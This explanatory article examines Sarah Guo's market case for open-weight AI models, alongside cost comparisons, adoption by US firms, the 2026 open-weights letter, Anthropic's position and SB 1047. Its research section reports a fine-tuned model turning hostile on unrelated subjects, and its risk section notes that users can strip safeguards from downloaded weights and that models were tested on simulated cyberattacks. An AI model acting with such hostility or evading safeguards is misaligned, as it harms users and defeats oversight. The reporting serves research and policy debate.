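# Sarah Guo's case for open-weight and open-source AI models

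## Who Sarah Guo is and what she has said about open models

Sarah Guo is an American venture capitalist who founded the AI investment firm Conviction and co-hosts the podcast *No Priors*. She expects AI models that anyone can download to stay good enough to help keep model sellers competing for customers. In *State of Startups and AI 2025*, a talk to software engineers, she said that "we should just assume that open source will do as open source does" and that "we can rely on the model market to compete for our business".

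Advocates of open release usually also claim that outside researchers can study and secure a model they can download, and that releasing it adds little danger to what people can already do with other models and tools. Guo does not appear to have written an essay that makes all of these arguments. Her known remarks are mostly about the market, so much of the rest of the case has to come from other people, including some founders whose companies she has funded.

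Guo came to AI through business software. AI Engineer's speaker biography, *Sarah Guo*, lists a degree spanning economics, literature and statistics at the University of Pennsylvania, a period at Goldman Sachs, and a move in 2013 to the venture firm Greylock, where she became a general partner in 2018 and invested in software, infrastructure, security and machine learning. As a teenager, she built the first website for her parents' technology company. She mentions on her personal page that her first computer ran Linux, the best-known open-source operating system.

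Guo started Conviction in October 2022 with a fund of $101 million, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026, the firm had three funds totalling close to a billion dollars and a staff of eight, four of whom invest, according to The AI Corner's newsletter profile *Sarah Guo Is Betting Nearly a Billion Dollars* (2026). Conviction also runs Embed, a grant programme for young AI companies. Guo and Elad Gil co-host *No Priors*, where they interview researchers, founders and officials, often about questions in which Conviction has money at stake.

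### What "open" means

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and for a big model it takes a lot of specialised hardware.

The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why it matters who has a model's weights. Moonshot let people use K3 from mid-July 2026 but scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that, in the meantime, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. They could only send requests to Moonshot. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that within three days the requests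 had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company had stopped taking new subscriptions.

During those days K3 was, for customers, a closed model, which is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. Publishing the weights makes K3 an open-weight model, which other organisations can host on their own machines and change. They most often change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples, such as a law firm's past memos or a retailer's support tickets. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) gave cost and ease of fine-tuning as the two reasons companies adopt Chinese models, and said that for many of them this is "easier than paying top dollar for a closed, proprietary model they don't need".

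K3's weights are free to download, but a company that wants to run them still has to find the chips or pay somebody who has them. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back or control how they are used, whereas it can withdraw or correct a closed model at any time.

Formally, "open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". It means that a model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for other people to study, change and share it freely. In conversation, many people in the industry use it for any model they can download. Guo did so in her 2025 talk, where her example of open source was DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models' weights but not their training data. It is therefore safest to read her "open source" as "open-weight", and her claims for it should hold for models whose training data is private.

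### The record of her statements

Guo's earliest reported position dates from mid-2023, when investors were putting very large first rounds into new model developers. She thought that training a model from scratch made sense for fewer than ten companies. According to The AI Corner, her reasons were that it took 20 to 30 researchers who really knew how to do it, at least 10,000 graphics chips, and months of work. She thought everyone else should apply existing models, fine-tune them, or build something else. Open weights suit this advice because a company that holds the weights can fine-tune as it pleases, but the advice doesn't depend on them, since some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

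Guo and Gil have returned to open models repeatedly on *No Priors*. Web Directions' episode list includes two that they recorded without a guest: one on consolidation in the model market and on small models (12 September 2024), and one on DeepSeek (7 February 2025). The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks appeared on 5 March 2025, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French model developer Mistral, has also been a guest. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's episode of 20 March 2026 has a section of about five and a half minutes headed "Open vs. Closed Source Models", according to timings in Play Podcasts. An episode two months later with the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras has nearly two minutes on "Open Source and Post-Trained Workloads", according to Podfriend. These headings show what the hosts discussed but are poor evidence of what either host thinks, since a good interviewer will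 raise views she doesn't share.

The 2025 talk is better evidence, because in it Guo gave her own view and advised engineers how to act on it. She said the market for models was "getting more competitive, not less". As support, she said the price of access to OpenAI's GPT-4 had fallen from $30 to $2 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) in about 18 months, and that smaller models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs, cost about 10 cents. She also showed figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, in which Anthropic had taken share from OpenAI and Google had then recovered. She named two new labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. She turned to DeepSeek only after this, calling its models "reasonably competitive" at a "claimed fraction of the training cost". She advised engineers to "plan for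 a world that is multi-model".

Most of that evidence is about closed models. The fifteenfold fall in price was OpenAI's, and the three companies trading places on the chart were selling access to models whose weights they kept. In this passage, open models are one of several sources of pressure, and perhaps not the largest. Guo was also making a forecast for buyers. She did not say there that developers should release their weights or that governments should protect the practice. Attributing those views to her is an extrapolation, though it may well be right, because someone who is pleased that the market is competitive probably won't want some of the competitors banned.

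She held the same general outlook a year later. In a March 2026 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Conviction's Sarah Guo on the SaaSpocalypse, AI reskilling as a venture opportunity* (2026), she said she did not expect the software industry to consolidate into a handful of labs. She reasoned that companies such as Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, work in fields the labs are not trying to enter. This argument is about applications and could hold even if every model were closed.

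Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared computing and data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interpreted it as an attempt to head off any move in Washington to ban or limit such models on safety grounds. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including the investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Y Combinator. Guo's firm, Conviction, was not on the published list, which includes no individuals, so Guo could not have appeared on it herself. The firm's absence is hard to interpret, since it may reflect a disagreement, a policy of not signing things, or just a small staff in a busy month.

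### What she stands to gain

Several of the companies Guo has backed did sign. The table shows which of the eight investments she named in her 2025 talk are on the list of signatories.

| Company | What it sells | Signed by 3 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Language models, some with open weights | Yes |
| Baseten | Inference, mostly on models its customers have modified | Yes |
| Cognition | A coding agent | Yes |
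| Cursor | A coding assistant that combines several models | No |
| Harvey | Software for lawyers | No |
| OpenEvidence | Medical research search for clinicians | No |
| Sierra | Customer-service agents | No |
| Thinking Machines | Models of its own | No |

Mistral and Baseten have the most direct interest in open weights. In an April profile of Guo, Fortune (2025) reported Mistral's latest valuation as $6 billion and Baseten's as $825 million. By mid-2026 investors had valued Baseten at $13 billion, almost sixteen times the earlier figure. The AI Corner reports that Guo has invested in every Baseten funding round, putting in more each time.

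Baseten earns its money by running models for other companies. About 95% of the tokens it processes come from dedicated deployments of models that customers have altered, according to No Priors' *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on the AI Inference Crunch* (2026), a summary of Srivastava's appearance on Guo's podcast. Customers generally need a model's weights to alter it and run it on Baseten, so much of the company's business depends on open releases. Blackbird, another Baseten investor, estimates in *Baseten* that the most advanced AI application companies direct 30 to 50% of their model spending to custom or open models, against 5% for the market as a whole. If the rest of the market moved to 30%, the share of spending available to a company like Baseten would grow sixfold. Blackbird and Guo both have an obvious reason to expect this, since their investments would benefit.

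The application companies in her portfolio, such as Harvey and Sierra, buy models, so they gain from cheap supply whether the weights are open or not. Both also have ties to OpenAI, the leading closed developer. Guo told her audience in 2025 that OpenAI was Harvey's seed investor and that Bret Taylor of Sierra chairs OpenAI's board. A good open model lowers these companies' costs, but it also lowers costs for any newcomer who wants to compete with them. Her portfolio as a whole does best when many model suppliers compete hard, which is close to what she told the engineers to expect. In the same passage, she recommended Baseten to them by name, some minutes after telling them that she was an investor in it.

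Guo owns no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic because by 2023 both companies were too large for a fund of Conviction's size. She has said she would happily take Anthropic stock at the market price. Many investors do hold shares in the two labs, and their interest is the opposite of hers. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported that the two labs took more than 60% of all the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, and described the industry's new liking for open models as a threat to the returns those investors expect. Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, probably see open models as a source of demand for what they sell or own. If readers discounted every opinion from someone with money at stake, they would have few people in the industry to listen to.

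Her stake matters more for some of her claims than for others. The fall in the price of GPT-4 is easy to check against published prices. Her account of what is working among startups is harder to verify, because it draws partly on user and revenue figures in the thousands of applications that Embed receives each year. Outsiders cannot see those figures or tell which ones she left out, so her stake is a reason to look for a second source for that account.

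We also can't assume that Guo's investments produced her opinion. She first backed Baseten in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when there was hardly any business in serving open language models. She cannot have been promoting an investment that did not yet depend on them. Her later, larger investments are stronger evidence. By then she knew what Baseten's customers were running, which suggests that she believes what she says about demand.

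The wider case for open release has to establish more than demand. An investor in Baseten profits when companies run models they have downloaded. She would make the same profit if somebody else used the same weights to commit fraud or write malicious software, because the loss would fall on people with no part in the investment. Her investment is therefore fairly good evidence that she expects open models to find customers, but it is not evidence about whether releasing them is safe.

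## Competition and startup access

Advocates of open release argue that it protects startups from the few companies able to train the best models. Their argument has four steps:

1. A handful of frontier labs, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest current level of ability, could come to control the models that every AI startup needs.
2. Those labs also sell products of their own, so they compete with the startups that buy from them.
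3. A startup that can download a model's weights gets a lower price, control over the model, and a way to leave a supplier that treats it badly.
4. Open release therefore keeps the market for AI products open to newcomers.

Guo thinks competition among model sellers is growing, which conflicts with the argument's opening step. The worry about concentration comes from other investors. In *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the venture firm Foundation Capital writes that a world with only a handful of models "concentrates judgment" about what people may build and who gets access.

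Guo accepts that the labs want to take business from their customers. According to The AI Corner, she thinks they have tried to build both general and industry-specific products but have not yet succeeded. Blackbird goes further, saying that companies that pay the labs for access are "funding the development of their own competitors". Guo's advice to use several models brings her close to advocates of open models on price and the freedom to switch providers, though she meant both closed and open models. Others make the argument for open release specifically. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, for example, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect startups around the world to build on open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify.

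### Her bet against the labs

Guo's main public argument is that the labs cannot build all the products that people build on top of models, and she has invested most of Conviction's money based on that view.

According to The AI Corner, Guo reasons that each large organisation has one "A-team", which works on the top priority, while weaker teams run most of its other products. A startup whose rival is Google's 27th priority is therefore competing with a well-funded product that few people at Google care about. Guo thinks Anthropic's best people work on the model itself, so software for lawyers or doctors won't get their attention. She also thinks this software can draw on customers' labour budgets, which are far larger than their software budgets.

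Harvey is her best evidence. Its seed investor, OpenAI, now sells legal tools, as does Anthropic, yet Harvey's revenue tripled in a year to $300 million. It employs 200 lawyers, many of whom teach customers' lawyers how to use the product. Her Windsurf example is weaker. In her 2025 talk, Guo cited OpenAI's $3 billion agreement to buy the coding company as proof that the labs don't think they can "steamroll everyone", but the deal collapsed within weeks. Even if it had gone through, it would have shown both that a lab finds good applications hard to build and that it can buy them.

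The AI Corner raises a further difficulty. If models keep getting better at writing software, a lab's 27th product becomes cheaper to build every quarter, and the lab may no longer need its best people to work on it.

Even if Guo is right, Harvey could do well by having three closed labs compete for its business. Open weights become important only if closed labs won't compete hard enough on price and terms, or will use them to favour their own products.

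Some evidence supports that premise. The AI Corner reports that token prices rose in 2026, in some cases a hundredfold, and that large customers complained publicly. *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) also describes companies reeling from their bills. But a chip shortage could raise prices even if competition were strong, and open models run on the same chips.

### What 10 billion tokens cost

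A startup that processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay $30,000 a month for a closed model if the price averaged $3 per million tokens, with nine tokens of input for each token of output. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, compared prices in July for open models run on another company's servers, using the same mix of input and output. The median open model near the frontier was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper.

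The startup could also rent eight chips and run an open model itself. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, and 730 hours in a month, the rent is $17,520 a month. An engineer to look after the system might cost another $20,000. The discounts in the table are Tunguz's, while the $3 token price, the hourly rent and the salary are round figures for illustration.

| Option | Price per million tokens | Monthly cost |
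|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $3.00 | $30,000 |
| Median open model, from a host | $2.55 | $25,500 |
| Cheapest open model, from a host | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| Open model on eight rented chips | flat rent | $17,520 |
| The same, with one engineer | flat rent and salary | $37,520 |

The break-even volume, in millions of tokens a month, is V = F / (p − c), where F is the fixed monthly cost of chips and staff, p is the price per million tokens that the startup would otherwise pay, and c is any extra cost per million tokens of running its own model. If the chips are rented at a flat rate, c is close to zero. Compared with using the closed model, the startup breaks even at about 5.8 billion tokens a month if it pays only for chips, and at about 12.5 billion if it also pays an engineer. At 10 billion tokens a month, hiring one engineer turns a monthly saving of $12,480 into a loss of $7,520.

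Compared with using the cheapest hosted model, the chips alone would not break even until about 58 billion tokens, and eight chips might not be able to process that many. Hosts have an advantage because they share their chips among many customers, while a startup has to rent enough for its busiest hour and pay for them overnight too. Baseten keeps more than 90% of its capacity in use, according to Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*. Few young companies can sign the contracts that good suppliers of Nvidia's newest chips want, which according to the same source run three to five years, with 20 to 30% of the total paid in advance.

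Differences in quality also affect how much the startup saves. If it sends every task to an open model and reruns the failures on the closed one, it saves money only if the share of tasks it reruns is below 1 minus the ratio of the open price to the closed price. That limit is 15% for the median open model, so a modest failure rate eliminates the saving, and 90% for the cheapest. Both limits leave out the cost of finding the failures, which may be the larger expense in work such as law.

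The largest open models need far more than eight ordinary chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, and just holding them would require 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 billion bytes of memory each. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that the best model that can run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index of ability.

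Most startups will probably rent open models by the token, as they do closed ones. Because the weights are available, they can still choose among hosts and move to their own machines if they grow. Running a model is hard enough to put many developers off. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers named computing costs, security and maintenance as obstacles more often than poor performance.

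### Who has adopted open models

American companies use open models in ordinary business, and many of those models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China jointly investigated three users, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and their two Republican chairmen released the report in November. The committees concluded that cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were driving adoption.

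Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 running each. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

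Anysphere, the maker of Cursor and one of Guo's investments, is the best example of the competition that advocates of open weights predict. Its coding tools rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also its suppliers, and it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Tunguz (2026) reported in March that Composer 2 nearly matched the leading models at one-eighth of the price.

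Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and broader measures give different results. Mozilla's survey found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of them. But Blackbird estimated that custom and open models accounted for only 5% of spending.

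Price explains part of the gap. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 5% of spending would buy about a third of all tokens. At 30% of the closed price, it would buy about 15%. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Guo noted in her 2025 talk that its figures were biased because many companies buy directly from OpenAI. Open models therefore seem to handle a substantial minority of the work for a small share of the spending.

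### Kimi K3 and the incentive to invest

Kimi K3 brought open models close to the frontier in July 2026. Scientific American reported that in Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of K3's weights to the same month. By September, closed models held the top four places in Mozilla's ranking and open models held the next four. K3 led a website-building contest in which developers voted without knowing which model they were judging. It did worse in professional office work, where Fable 5 was 92 points ahead on a chess-style rating, which implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

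Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The economic objection is that a frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. If anyone can host it, competing hosts will push its price down towards the cost of running it, leaving nothing to pay for training. Investors who expect this will not fund the next model, and startups will have less to build on.

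Ball's employer sells closed models, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Airbnb's and DoorDash's free use of open models is a good example of the problem. The House chairmen also say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that they extracted much of their models' ability from the outputs of American models. If so, open models partly depend on the investment that Ball says they will discourage.

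So far, though, investors show little sign of being put off. The AI Corner reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, while cheap open models were already available. Developers can also earn money from a model they give away. Moonshot still sells access to K3, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets a company short of chips reach customers through other companies' computers.

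The strength of Ball's objection probably depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates the delay at a little over four months. During that time a closed lab can charge more for abilities nobody else offers, and judging by the revenue figures, this has been enough. If the delay shrank to a few weeks, the objection would be much stronger.

### The July letter

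K3 came out while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. On 23 July, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The next day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

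Its signatories make almost all of the competition argument. They write that open weights let startups build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also write that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models, and keep customers from being locked into a single provider. They defend distillation but accept that unlawful copying needs a legal remedy.

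Microsoft and 24 others signed the first version of the letter. Conviction is not among them, nor is it on Microsoft's August list. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although both keep their best models closed. Anthropic did not sign, but said it was not advocating a ban on open weights.

The signatories give no figures and rely heavily on the history of open-source software. That comparison only partly fits, because volunteers can maintain and improve a program with ordinary computers, while a new frontier model needs a company willing to pay for a very large training run. Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

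### Depending on Chinese releases

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison fits DoorDash poorly. The company estimated that one Chinese model, part of a larger system, would take six months to replace, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

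The chairmen's argument about hidden use is stronger, because Composer 2's Chinese base model became public only when an outside developer identified it. They propose an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains, and they want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

A startup's more serious dependence is on the next release. Weights from July 2026 will still work in 2028, but they will be old, and no one is obliged to release newer ones. Terms are already tightening. Lambert notes that K3's licence requires a company that sells inference to get a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue, far below the $1 billion that Baseten expected for 2026. The chairmen add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American rules could also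 cut supply. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expected Washington to ban or indefinitely delay any open release well above a set level of ability.

More developers in more countries would reduce this risk. Thinking Machines, another of Guo's investments, released the open-weight model Inkling in July under a permissive licence. Four months later, the chairmen still found no American open model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility.

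## Research, security and the added risk of open release

Guo does not appear to have publicly argued that open release helps researchers and defenders, or that it adds little danger, so both claims have to be judged on other people's arguments for them.

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Researchers who hold a model's weights can record what happens inside it as it produces an answer, which closed developers rarely allow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, does some of this research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that its Model Transparency team does work that needs access to weights.

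Open weights also let researchers repeat each other's experiments. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving hostile answers on unrelated subjects. A few months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, the smallest of which had about half a billion weights. They then looked inside one for the cause, which they could not have done with GPT-4o. Published weights stay the same, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire it before anyone can check a result.

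For defenders, the main attraction of open models is privacy. In 2025, Cisco released a security model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and small enough for companies to run themselves. A bank could use it to analyse a break-in without sending details of its network to an outside company.

Researchers can learn less from a model's weights without its training data. A researcher who finds bad behaviour in one of DeepSeek's models, for example, cannot trace it to particular documents, or retrain the model without them to see whether the behaviour disappears. The researcher also cannot check whether the training data included the answers to a test. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote a 2025 paper on managing the risks of open-weight models. According to the research organisation FAR.AI's page on him, the paper identifies 16 technical problems and argues that a science of open-model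 safety needs open methods and evaluations as well as weights.

The comparison with open-source software in the July letter Microsoft published is also imperfect for security. Inspection improves such software because a programmer can read a faulty line, fix it and send everyone the fix. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a researcher who makes a downloaded model safer cannot replace the copies other people hold.

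### How to count the added risk

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess the danger of open models. An analyst first names a threat, then asks how serious it is and what defences exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, which the group called marginal risk, and asks how easily people could defend against it. The group found that the studies available at the time were not good enough to measure marginal risk, and it did not conclude that the risk was small. Those studies dealt with much weaker models than today's.

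Marginal risk is the chance of harm if the developer releases the model minus the chance of harm if it doesn't, or P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release).

Suppose that after a release there is a 3% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network, and that such an attack would cost $5 billion. The figures here and in the table are invented.

| What attackers have without the release | Chance without the release | Added chance | Added expected loss per year |
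|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older software | 1.0% | 2.0 points | $100 million |
| A closed model of similar ability, with safeguards | 2.0% | 1.0 point | $50 million |
| A slightly weaker open model | 2.8% | 0.2 points | $10 million |

The same model's added risk varies tenfold across the rows, depending on the baseline. It could even be negative if hospitals used the model to find and fix their security weaknesses before attackers found them.

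Critics object that the last row doesn't show how small risks add up. If ten developers in turn each release a slightly better model, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points, the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 3%, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little. A single developer that holds back achieves almost nothing if the others go ahead, so the objection is a stronger argument for a common limit than for individual restraint. Judging such a limit requires comparing all ten releases with none.

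Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open release, because a developer cannot recall published weights. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors. If the true risk in the example were 6%, a closed developer could ban users or withdraw the model when problems first appeared, while an open one could only warn people. This matters quite a lot for a model whose abilities nobody has fully tested, but little for one far behind the frontier.

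### Four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open models trail closed ones in cyberattacks. It tested two likely leaders among open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually required at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

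AISI also had the models attempt complete attacks on simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it draws on fewer tests. The results also don't show whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

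The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open model. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its testers did not try hard to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

People who think the added risk is small can use this estimate as a baseline. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.2, customers had been able to buy similar abilities for four months, and DeepSeek's slightly weaker model was already available. Critics see those four months as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses while someone still controls the best tools. Open release then gives attackers the same tools without monitoring, and often at a lower price. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts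 with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Neither side can work out the added risk from the lag alone, because the risk also depends on how many attackers only the safeguards on closed models hold back, which AISI did not try to measure. The argument that each step is small is also weaker when models' abilities jump. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A lag of four to seven months would put open models at that level between August and November, although AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether they would reach it.

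### Anthropic's statement and the replies

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

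In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. He asks instead for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and on industrial-scale distillation.

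Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within a day, so evidence that open models help cyber defenders would not show that they help defenders in biology.

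The Next Web replied by citing Anthropic's own objection to an export-control order. In June, the order restricted two of Anthropic's models by users' nationality, and the company switched both off worldwide because it could not practically enforce the rule on a shared cloud service. Anthropic objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available in other models, including GPT-5.5. The Next Web considers this the same argument the signatories make for open weights, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules.

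That is a good argument against a ban, which Amodei also opposes. It is a weaker argument against testing, since two equally capable models can carry different risks if only one developer can respond to misuse. But Amodei does not explain what a regulator should do when an open model fails a test and closed models of similar ability are already on sale.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticised Anthropic's emphasis on China. Anthropic sells to the American government and military, so the firm argued that Anthropic objects only to powerful AI in the wrong state's hands, which "is not a safety argument". This fairly describes Amodei's main worry, that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, and he accepts that open weights are irrelevant to it. But his worry about cyber and biological attacks applies to models from any country. He also admits that testing would have to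 be global to work, which means persuading China to take part.

### SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a testing requirement two years earlier in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The amended text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to publish a safety plan, test their models, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from biological or similar weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm.

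The bill had its own version of marginal risk. The early draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed counted an ability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The amended text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than models covered by the bill. A developer therefore could not have defended itself by showing that a rival's covered model already gave out the same instructions. This rule fixed the baseline for comparison, which partly answered the worry about many small increases in risk. The bill also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or "materially enabled", but the baseline for that exclusion was less certain. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same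 thing anyway.

Advocates of open models objected most to the shutdown rule. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development, as saying that developers would have to be able to halt all derivative models, including copies that other people had downloaded. The amended text, however, limits the duty to copies that the developer controls.

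Under the June draft, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, whatever the cost. In August, Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, which is already above that minimum. The change would have exempted people who fine-tuned models at that threshold only once computing prices fell by more than two-thirds. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, stresses in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the $10 million figure. The August amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care", removed a planned new regulator, and limited most fines to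 violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model for less than $10 million had no duties. The company that had released the model still had to test how other people might modify it and take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. The drafting left some doubt about how far these duties went, because the definition of a modified copy, read literally, includes copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million but leaves out cheaper ones, which most users would make.

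Dean Ball argued in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill's liability rules would make open release of future frontier models "challenging, if not impossible". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied to such criticism that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risk early without unduly burdening open models. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that developers already faced some liability, since the common law has never excused a harm because a computer caused it. Ball was probably right about the most capable models. A developer that cannot monitor its users has to take reasonable care entirely before release, which may be impossible for a model with dangerous abilities. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on whether anyone should release such a model.

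The State Senate approved the final version by 30 votes to 9 on 29 August 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and the governor vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention open source. His reasoning only partly helps advocates of open models, because a law that covered small models could affect many more open releases than SB 1047 would have.

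### Guo and the bill's supporters

Opponents of SB 1047 had collected signatures for a veto in *Open Letter*, which said the bill "would stifle open-source AI development". One signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Joseph Gonzalez, added that open development was essential to research on AI safety. The list has 228 entries, a few of them duplicates, and includes investors at Andreessen Horowitz and Floodgate. Guo, Gil and Conviction are not on it. The organisers were still adding names in mid-September, and many people who disliked the bill never signed anything, so her absence is weak evidence of what she thought.

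Five months after the veto, Guo interviewed Hendrycks on *No Priors*. The Action Fund affiliated with his Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, according to Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The timings in No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025) show that the 36-minute episode included about five minutes each on national security, the use of AI as a weapon, the security of computing hardware, and a proposal that Hendrycks calls "mutually assured AI malfunction", and less than three on advice for the new administration in Washington. SB 1047 and open weights do not appear in any of the episode's headings.

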